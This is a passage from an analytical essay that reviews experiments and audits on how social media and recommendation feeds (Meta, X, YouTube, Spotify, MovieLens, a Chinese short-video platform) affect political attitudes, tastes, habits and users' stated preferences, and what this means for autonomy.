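Before the experiment on X, the best evidence came from the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political knowledge, affective polarization and positions on issues did not change significantly.

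The null result from Meta's experiment agrees with half of the results from X. Meta's users were already on the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could test only the effect of leaving it. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, raised a similar objection when the results came out. She argued that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups, whose posts would have flooded their chronological feeds (Stars and Stripes, 2023). If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, she identified the reason for the null result more than two and a half years before the paper on X appeared.

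Meta's comparison algorithm was also unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. They estimate that its share of news views fell by about 24%. Participants who kept the algorithm may therefore have seen less untrustworthy news than usual, which makes the experiment a weaker test of Facebook's ordinary ranking.

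According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), people with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. They had replaced some of their time on one engagement-optimized feed with time on others, so the experiment did not show what they would have believed without such feeds. Some of their friends also kept the algorithm, which could still influence them through what those friends posted.

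Meta's other experiments had similar results. Reducing posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no detectable effect on eight preregistered measures of attitudes, and hiding reshared posts did not reduce polarization. People in these experiments still saw most of what they had followed, and leaving the platform altogether may have a larger effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment before the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the preregistered significance threshold.

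### Slanted recommendations and hostile posts

Some critics of YouTube have claimed that its recommendations radicalize people by leading them to ever more extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim in four experiments with 8,883 people, on a website built to look like YouTube. In the first three experiments, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each video after the first from four recommendations drawn from YouTube's own. Some participants got slanted lists, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while the others got two videos from each side.

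Liberals who received slanted lists of recommended videos chose about 6 percentage points more liberal videos, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. If everyone had chosen at random, the difference would have been about 12 points in each group, so the recommendations affected viewing largely by changing which videos were available.

The slanted lists hardly changed opinions. On a scale from 0 for the most liberal answers to 1 for the most conservative, they had only two detectable effects, 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. The researchers had enough participants to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably didn't miss a large one. In the fourth experiment, they chose the videos themselves and showed some people increasingly extreme ones about the minimum wage. These had no more effect than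 videos that stayed equally extreme throughout. The videos could still persuade people, since moderates' opinions shifted depending on which side the videos took.

This is good evidence against the claim that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalizes most viewers, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the recommendations weren't based on each person's viewing history. Participants also couldn't leave with new subscriptions that would shape what they saw for the next year. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects, or large effects on a small group of susceptible people.

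A more targeted change to a feed did affect people within a week. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their For You feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

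For seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added about eleven a day to other people's. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 points warmer than their controls did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated it 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. They did not test whether the effects lasted.

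The other experiments on X and Facebook may have found no effect on affective polarization because switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the hostile posts. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert draws the same contrast but warns that feelings were running high during the campaign and that the participants' feeds were already full of politics.

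The experiment shows the effects of hostile posts, but not that optimizing for engagement favours them. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Moving the hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked or shared posts. X could apparently have shown fewer of them without losing much engagement.

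### Changed opinions and autonomy

Learning changes beliefs too. In the fourth YouTube experiment, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, for example about automation or how the minimum wage affects businesses. If a woman watches a video about small restaurants, weighs what it says and changes her mind about the minimum wage, few people would think her new opinion is less her own because a feed recommended the video. She would give the same survey answer if she had only heard a slogan forty times, so researchers can't tell from the answer how she formed her opinion.

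The experiments give only hints about how people came to their new opinions. X's algorithm more than halved the share of posts from news organizations, so people who switched it on had less professionally checked reporting to learn from. *The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding political leaders' posts on X made people less susceptible to misinformation, which suggests that the choice of posts can affect how accurate people's beliefs are. But a mistaken belief, like a mistaken choice, can still be autonomous. It is harder to tell whether the shift in priorities came from learning. Someone may come to think that immigration matters more than health care because she has learned something about immigration, or only because she has seen many posts about it.

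In the experiment with hostile posts, 74% of participants reported that the extension had no impact on their experience, and people can hardly reflect on an influence they haven't noticed. For that reason, the colder feelings some participants developed towards the other party may not be fully their own, but the same would apply to the warmer feelings others developed, since those participants were generally just as unaware of the cause. Anyone who objects only to the colder feelings is therefore objecting to hostility, and needs a reason other than autonomy.

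Even when a feed has clearly changed opinions on average, nobody can tell whose opinions it changed. About 25% of the people who switched X's algorithm on found the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who didn't switch. If the algorithm moved nobody the other way, roughly a fifth of those who held this view after switching would not have held it otherwise. Their view is feed-formed in the sense used here, while the rest would have held it anyway. Both groups gave the same survey answer, and the people themselves may not know which group they are in.

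A null result doesn't show that people's opinions are autonomous either. The 1,841 people who turned off X's algorithmic feed ended up with much the same opinions as those who stayed on it. Some may have thought their opinions over and still agreed with them. Others may have kept them because the activists they had started following months earlier were still posting every day.

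## Do feeds create tastes and habits, or discover them?

Researchers can find out whether a feed has changed someone's view of immigration by asking her. Most of the evidence about tastes comes from records of what people watched, which are harder to interpret. Suppose Ines watches throat singing every evening once her feed starts to include it. The feed may have created a taste or revealed a latent one. It may have given her information, such as which singers are worth watching, or got her into the habit of opening the app after dinner. Or she may not have changed at all, and may watch more singing only because the feed offers more of it.

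| What the feed did | What researchers should then observe |
|---|---|
| Created a taste | Ines is indifferent to the first videos. After many of them, she chooses singing more often from a varied list, and she still does so without the feed. |
| Revealed a latent taste | She likes singing from the first few videos, and would have liked it as much if a friend had played it to her. |
| Supplied information | Her expectations of videos she hasn't seen change. Anyone who told her the same facts would have had the same effect. |
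| Built a habit | She opens the app at the usual time even when she doesn't expect to enjoy it. |
| Kept showing it | She watches the same fraction of the singing videos she sees as before, and watches fewer as soon as the feed offers fewer. |

Taking the feed away would show whether anything in Ines had changed, but it would not distinguish a created taste from a discovered one, since both should last. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how she reacted at the start. Some tastes would still be hard to classify. Many people dislike coffee at first but love it after hundreds of cups. They always had the capacity to like coffee but not the preference, so this counts as a created taste.

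The distinction matters because, if the feed only found a preference Ines already had, the platform can say it is giving her what she wanted anyway.

### The sleep reminders that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to put down their phones at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

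The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of the reminders for each of these users until one appeared in their feed. Each person therefore got at most one boosted video, in a feed that typically contains about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treated users spent 2.18% more time on the app overall and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. After the campaign ended, their total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and their late-night use was 6.9% higher in the first week and 3.6% higher in the eighth.

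Only 18% of treated users had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2% of the others. If the whole effect came from people who got a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign, which is a surprisingly large response to one video of under thirty seconds.

Luo and colleagues argue that the boost revealed an unmet demand. Before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it seldom showed them any and collected little data that could correct the estimate. When the boost showed these users a celebrity, they responded, the system updated its estimate, and their feeds stayed different after the boost ended. The researchers call this "forced exploration". Their formal model treats each user's preference as fixed, so it cannot represent a taste that the feed created.

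Several findings support this account. In laboratory studies of mere exposure, each viewing changed people's ratings very little, so one short video is unlikely to create a taste. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming, anime and sport also took up a larger share of the treated users' recommendations, and cars and books a smaller one. The categories that gained most were generally those that had appeared alongside celebrity content in its fans' feeds before the experiment. The treated users didn't watch more live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking system doesn't select, so they had not simply grown fonder of the whole app.

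But if the system discovered an unmet demand, much more of it was for gaming videos than for celebrity videos. In those eight weeks, the average treated user's feed contained 1.2 more gaming videos a day than the average control user's, and 0.18 more celebrity videos. Most treated users never saw a reminder, so both increases may have been about six times larger for those who did, but the increase in gaming videos would still have been far larger.

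Treated users also watched a larger fraction of the videos they were shown. Control users' feeds contained about 17.5 gaming videos a day, of which they watched 6.5, or about 37%. Treated users got 18.7 and watched 7.1, or about 38%. There were similar increases in almost every category. If the feed had only shown people more videos from the categories they liked, without choosing better videos within each category, these fractions would have stayed roughly the same.

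Luo and colleagues think the system also got better at choosing which gaming video to show to whom. They consider another explanation, that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity content. If so, the fraction watched should have risen most in the categories closest to celebrity content, and they found no clear sign that it did. This is a fair argument against advertising, but people may have become more willing to watch videos in general, which would also raise the fraction in every category. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. Researchers could check by showing both groups the same randomly chosen videos. If only the matching had improved, both groups would watch the same fraction.

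Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They reasoned that the system had the most room to improve its predictions for people who had been shown a moderate amount of celebrity content, because its predictions for everyone else were already fairly certain. The celebrity share of recommendations did rise most in the two groups with moderate exposure, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

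They also argue against habit, saying it would have made people repeat their old viewing, not move to different categories. That may be true of habits about what to watch, but people can also get into the habit of staying up late. Someone who stayed up until two for a week because the videos were unusually good might keep reaching for the phone at that hour. The increase in late-night use lasted longer than the increase in total use and shrank gradually, as one might expect of a fading habit. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so extra viewing at night could itself have changed the mix of recommendations.

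The reminders may have reduced late-night use for some people. Among users who had not opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this result is only marginally significant.

The experiment is good evidence that a small change in what people see can alter a feed for weeks, but weaker evidence that their tastes already existed. One video probably didn't create a taste for games, but eight weeks of a feed with more games might have strengthened one. The platform never took the feed away, so nobody knows what the treated users would have chosen without it.

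### Information and displayed ratings

A recommendation can also change what people choose by giving them information. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated this effect from the effect of bringing an item to someone's attention. They ran a six-month experiment with about 1,000 users of MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three groups of similar predicted appeal.

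The researchers never asked users about the control films or recommended them. They put the "exposure-only" films in a survey that showed each film's title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like it. Films in the recommended group could appear both in the survey and among the site's eight "top picks", with the rating the site predicted the user would give.

| Group of films | Could appear in the survey | Could appear in "top picks" | Share that users watched |
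|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | Yes | No | 1.4% |
| Recommended | Yes | Yes | 3.0% |

Drawing attention to a film therefore added 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it added 1.8. Users were also much more likely to open the page with the film's trailer, cast and synopsis if the site had recommended it, but not if they had only seen it in the survey. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction, but it had little effect on already firm expectations.

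This pattern suggests that the recommendations mainly helped people predict what they would enjoy. If Ines likes slow Japanese films and learns that a certain film is slow and Japanese, she may watch it without any change in her taste. Her expectation might also move towards the site's number just because she has seen it. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), the experiment's plan, anticipates this problem and treats the fall in uncertainty as the better sign of learning.

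Watching a film takes two hours, so MovieLens users have reason to read about it first. A short-video feed starts the next video before the user has decided anything, so she learns whether she likes it by watching. She learns less from the recommendation itself, and the feed has more influence over what she tries. MovieLens also has no advertising business, and a commercial platform that predicts clicks might give people less useful information about what they will enjoy.

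Seeing a predicted rating can also affect how much people say they liked something after trying it. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reviews a series of experiments on this effect, including the laboratory studies of television programmes in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In a typical experiment, the researchers secretly raised or lowered a rating and showed it to participants, who then watched a programme, heard a song or read a joke and rated it themselves.

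For each star the researchers added to the displayed rating, participants' own ratings rose by about 0.35 stars on average. If Ines would otherwise have given a programme three stars, a prediction one star higher would typically lead her to give it 3.35. Participants gave these ratings immediately after the programme, so poor memory can't explain the effect. In another experiment, participants named a price for songs they had just sampled, and each added star raised that price by almost 20%.

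It is harder to say whether the participants' enjoyment changed. Ines may enjoy the programme exactly as much as before and treat the displayed rating as a hint about what "four stars" means. The experiment with prices makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because people had to translate the stars into money. Adomavicius and colleagues describe the effect as "pollution" of the preference data, which assumes that the displayed rating distorts a true preference. But if people partly work out what they like when they are asked, the rating may have helped to form the preference.

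The most relevant finding for feeds may be that lists of recommended items without ratings had no discernible effect on people's later judgements. TikTok doesn't show Ines a predicted rating for the next video, so this research gives little reason to think that she likes a video more because TikTok chose it. Average ratings from other users did bias people's judgements, about as much as personal predictions did, which suggests that a visible count of likes might too. But the experiments in the review tested star ratings, and like counts may not work the same way.

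### Habits of use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether app use is habit-forming and how much of that use comes from self-control problems. They call app use habit-forming if using apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow, and they define a self-control problem as using apps more today than one would have chosen in advance.

In a 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, and in the next three weeks it was 12 minutes lower. Since the money had stopped, the most natural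 explanation is that using the apps less had weakened the habit.

Participants predicted this well. They expected the payments to cut their use by 52 minutes a day and expected some of the reduction to last. But those who knew payments were coming hardly cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made the paid weeks easier. People seem to understand that their use is habit-forming but not to take this into account when they use their phones.

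To test for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let another random group set daily time limits on their own apps. The limits were optional, and most people who set one could not immediately override it. Even so, 78% had limits strict enough to matter in the last three weeks of the study. Access to the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which suggests they were not content with how they used their phones.

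The researchers then used a mathematical model to estimate how much people would use the apps in the long run if they had no self-control problems. They estimated that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because of habit. Using the apps less today makes people want them slightly less tomorrow, so the reductions build up. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits decay. The estimates also vary widely between people. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

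We can't tell from these results how much of the habit comes from ranking. The experiment measured total time on six kinds of app, including a web browser, and didn't compare an engagement-optimized feed with any other. Ines might become just as attached to a chronological feed of her friends' photographs.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the experiment in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*. They point out that habit formation alone needn't make people worse off, because it could reflect learning or investment. For example, a person who has spent a year finding good cooking channels has a better reason to open the app than she did at the start. They distinguish features that people use in the moment but would choose in advance not to have from features so entertaining that people want to allow themselves more. Both kinds increase viewing time, and they call for more research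 on how to tell them apart. They also note that short-form video has grown dramatically since 2020, so the old estimates may not fit today's feeds.

### When the recommendations stop

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and other researchers from MIT and Spotify, reports an experiment that followed Spotify users after their personalized recommendations had ended. The test ran for two weeks in 2019 and included 852,937 paying subscribers who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a model picked the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

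The personalized group played 28.9% more podcasts per person. The increase came entirely from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

People in the personalized group also listened to a narrower range. Holtz and colleagues measured range with Shannon entropy,

H = −(sum over all categories of s × ln s),

where s is the share of a person's listening in a category such as comedy or true crime. Someone who divides her listening equally among three categories scores 1.10, someone who divides it equally between two scores 0.69, and someone who keeps to one scores 0. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. At the same time, listeners in that group differed more from one another. The popular podcasts had given the control group more in common.

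The personalized group also played about 10% more podcasts outside the home screen, from the search page, their own libraries and other parts of the app. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations might affect people's preferences. A more ordinary explanation is that Spotify hid the row of suggestions as soon as someone had played or followed a podcast, so a person who wanted the next episode could no longer find it there and might well have searched for it.

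After the two weeks, the researchers tracked listening until mid-July. The differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. They should have persisted if the personalized suggestions had either given people lasting tastes or revealed strong latent ones, because someone who has come to love true-crime podcasts can keep playing them. The simplest explanation is that most people listened to what they were shown and stopped when it was no longer shown.

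That conclusion needs some caution. The gap could also have closed because people in the control group took a little longer to find podcasts they liked. Podcasts appeared on Spotify's home screen much more often at some times than at others during those months, which affected how much everyone listened. Two weeks is also a short time to acquire a taste. The control group had recommendations too, so the experiment compared two ways of recommending podcasts, not a feed with no feed. The researchers recorded what people played, not how much they liked it.

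Newer field experiments have done little to fill this gap. The Chinese platform's feed kept running for the eight weeks after the sleep reminders. The experiment on X surveyed people who had left the algorithmic feed, but only about politics. Displayed ratings are easy to study in a laboratory, but Adomavicius and colleagues report that little research has tested whether the ratings' effect lasts even a day. Researchers could test this directly by giving people different feeds for several months, suspending the feeds, and then letting everyone choose from the same list and say how much they enjoyed what they chose.

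## What does it show when people engage with content they say they do not want?

Some researchers have compared what users say they want with what feeds select or what users do, and the two often don't match. People reply to posts they would rather not have seen, and some use an app every day but wish nobody had it. These gaps arise in several ways, some of which have little to do with self-government, so a gap alone doesn't prove that a person isn't governing herself.

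### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report a February 2023 audit of Twitter (now X). They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

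The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 |
| The tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| The author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| The tweet made me angry | +0.27 |
| The tweet made me happy | +0.12 |
| I feel better about the other political side | −0.17 |
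| I want to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| I want to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked, but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Both differences are small. Because participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, the overall difference of 0.06 standard deviations amounts to at most three tweets in a hundred changing from "no" to "yes", and the political difference to at most nine in a hundred changing from "yes" to "no".

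Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey (happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety) when they read the algorithm's tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring people back.

The audit shows that a feed built for engagement offers people political posts they say they don't want. It didn't record whether participants clicked on or replied to any of these tweets, so it doesn't show that they engaged with the ones they rejected.

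The people who engage with content and the people who disapprove of it may be different people. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets engaging with them constructively. In surveys, the broader public either preferred the constructive tweets or had no preference. If a keen minority does most of the liking, a platform can reward posts that most people dislike without anyone acting against their own wishes.

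The audit also captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the audit's baseline, because an algorithmic feed affects which accounts people follow.

### Replies to posts that clash with a user's values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with their general values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X answered a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then assessed which values the posts in each person's For You and Following feeds expressed.

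Posts from the accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to clash with them. In an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, the researchers say the algorithm favoured posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It tended to demote posts about looking after people and protecting nature.

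The researchers think replies explain much of the clash. People mostly respond to posts by liking them, and they like plenty of posts that fit their values. They reply less often, and often to posts that clash with their values. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the researchers infer that the algorithm weighted replies far more heavily than likes. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but that seems to be true only of replies.

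In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply counted ten times as much as a like, so replies could matter a great deal even if they were rare. If 6.8% of a user's interactions were replies and the rest were likes, replies would supply about 42% of the weighted total. X's ranking in 2024 may have used different weights. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, publicly confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said it no longer did. He said that X raised the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold in July 2026, and that posts designed to enrage people became about ten times rarer in users' feeds.

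The posts the algorithm promoted were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. In their article, the researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein more cautiously told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content. A simpler possibility is that the algorithm promoted posts about tradition and order to everyone, which would give people who cared less about those values a mismatched feed even if they never replied to anything. The study was observational, so it can't settle which explanation is right. Researchers could ask a random group of users to stop replying for a month and see whether their feeds came to match their values better.

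Even a perfect measure of someone's values wouldn't show which posts they want. A woman who cares most about protecting nature may want to read about a plan to build on a marsh, if only to object to it. Epstein and several of his colleagues have nonetheless developed a way to rank feeds by users' stated values (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*).

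### One user with two selves

Sometimes a person's engagement does seem to conflict with their own stated preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all of them may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. A host who judges only by what the guest ate will refill it in either case.

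Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides. Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the probability that a video appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".
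- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self still wants another.
- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one video takes.

Once the reflective self has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it, and each one costs W. If the user opens the app at all, the averages are

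videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the videos the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those the user watched afterwards because the impulsive self kept going.

Suppose Ines's reflective self wants ten videos on average (q = 0.9). Each video is worth 2 to her, and the time it takes would be worth 1 if she spent it on something else. The platform then tries increasingly moreish videos that are otherwise no better or worse.

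| Moreishness (p) | Videos she wanted | Further videos | Total watched | Value to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

Her sessions nearly double in length while their value to her falls by 90%. At a moreishness of 0.95, she could expect to watch 19 videos too many, which would make the session worth −9. Her reflective self can foresee this, so she doesn't open the app. To the platform, it looks as though she liked each change more than the last and then suddenly left.

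A longer session can also mean that a user is better off. If the platform had instead found videos with no moreishness, and Ines's reflective self had wanted 19 of them, she would also have watched 19, but they would have been worth 19 to her instead of 1. Someone who saw only the length of her sessions couldn't tell these cases apart. The platform in the model tries to make users better off, but it fails because it takes their behaviour as a measure of their welfare.

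Sessions can grow longer and worse even when the user has no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues describe someone looking for a video on how to pair earphones with a phone. One clear video would serve her best, but four muddled ones would keep her watching longer. She has a sensible reason to watch each one, and the only problem is that the videos are bad.

They suggest that a platform could find out which case it is in by asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing the answer with how much they do spend. It could also insert breaks into the feed. If many people leave as soon as there is a break, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there.

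The model is harder to use as an argument against feeds because Ines's reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing what will happen. At a moreishness of 0.9, she expects to watch nine videos she won't want, but she opens the app anyway because the whole session is still worth slightly more to her than the alternative. She has therefore made a considered decision to start, even though she can't stop when she would like to. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that real people may be less far-sighted.

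### Using an app and wishing it away

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a gap between what people use and what they say they want that can be explained without supposing a second self. In an experiment, they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they would later draw an offer at random and make it only to students whose answers implied they would accept. Then they asked about deactivating the app for all participants at the student's university. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the average answers of people who used each app.

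| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, while the researchers ask other participants to do so too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to give up the app while others kept using it, but would have paid $24 for everyone to give it up together. People who didn't use TikTok or Instagram were willing to pay even more to have them switched off. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist, and was the main motive for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. By comparison, only 5% of participants said they would rather live in a world without a particular maps app.

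The result is more mixed than it looks from the averages. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid for the collective deactivation, but only 46% of Instagram users would. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly whether people would prefer a world without the platform, the order reversed: 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Perhaps some students wanted their campus off TikTok for a month but did not want the platform to disappear. A four-week deactivation at one university is also very different from abolition, and students may differ from other users.

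Still, the experiment shows that a person can use an app and wish it didn't exist without contradicting herself. Suppose a student opens Instagram to find out where everyone is going on Friday. She may have thought carefully and decided to use it because everyone else does, while wishing that they would all leave. Her wish is a complaint about her options, which is no evidence that her motives aren't her own. The complaint doesn't depend on ranking either. Bursztyn and colleagues argue for restricting design features that worsen the fear of missing out, but they didn't vary any such features, and a chronological Instagram might be just as hard to leave.

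### From poor signals to frustrated desires

Brown argues more generally that feeds work against self-government. He writes about authenticity, or being oneself, which partly means acting on motives that one reflectively endorses. His example of someone who fails to do so is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to practise law enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and truly wants to paint.

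Brown argues that behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires. Some behaviour, such as pausing for a few seconds because a video is flashy, hardly counts as action. A feed that relies on such signals will keep appealing to some desires that a person would rather not have. Brown concludes that feeds lead people to act against their second-order desires "by design". This can happen without anyone at the company being manipulative, as with the well-meaning platform in the two-selves model.

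There is good reason to accept that behaviour is a poor guide to people's second-order desires, but it doesn't follow that feeds systematically frustrate those desires. If a platform could learn nothing about them from viewing time, its feed would sometimes serve them and sometimes frustrate them, as a chronological feed would. A feed frustrates them systematically only if it favours content that people engage with but would rather not. The Twitter audit found a small effect of this kind for political tweets and a smaller one in the opposite direction for tweets overall. Epstein and colleagues' result fits Brown's conclusion better, because the posts that X promoted tended to clash with users' values.

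Neither study asked about second-order desires, however, such as wanting to be someone who doesn't stop to read angry tweets. That is a desire about oneself, and a person can have it without wanting to see fewer angry tweets, or the other way round. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people were willing to give up money for time limits, which comes closer, but the limits applied to whole apps and not to the way a feed ranks posts.

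### What a gap leaves open

Even when what someone does clearly differs from what she says she wants, her statement may be the less reliable of the two. Ines may tell a researcher that she wants more news about the economy because a serious person would, then spend the evening watching a man restore a rusty axe, perhaps simply because she likes it.

Answers meant to look good don't seem to explain everything in the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues used each person's answers to pick the ten tweets that person most wanted out of about twenty. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. People trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected those too. But the pool was small and might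 have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

A stated wish can also be uninformed. Brown argues that feeds can help people understand themselves, and he cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. If asked beforehand what she wanted to watch, she might not have mentioned such series. But people can also learn something false from a feed. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must be behaving like one, when the platform may be showing her the posts because of where she lives.

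Replying to a hateful post raises a different problem, because the reply may be a considered act. It takes more effort than lingering, and perhaps more thought. Suppose a nurse reads that measles is harmless and spends ten minutes writing a correction with figures. She replies because the post clashes with her values. Epstein and colleagues call such behaviour "reactive confrontation", but they observed which posts people replied to, not how much thought went into the replies. If the nurse's reply was deliberate, the failure is the platform's, because its system treated her objection as a request for more such posts.

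The result may still be bad for her. If thirty such posts arrive the next day, she can't write thirty careful replies, and after a month she may be snapping at strangers out of habit. Her first reply can be fully her own even if later ones aren't. She may instead be glad to see the posts, because she thinks someone ought to answer them. Epstein told 404 Media that he suspects many people care about seeing diverse content, though he has no data on this.

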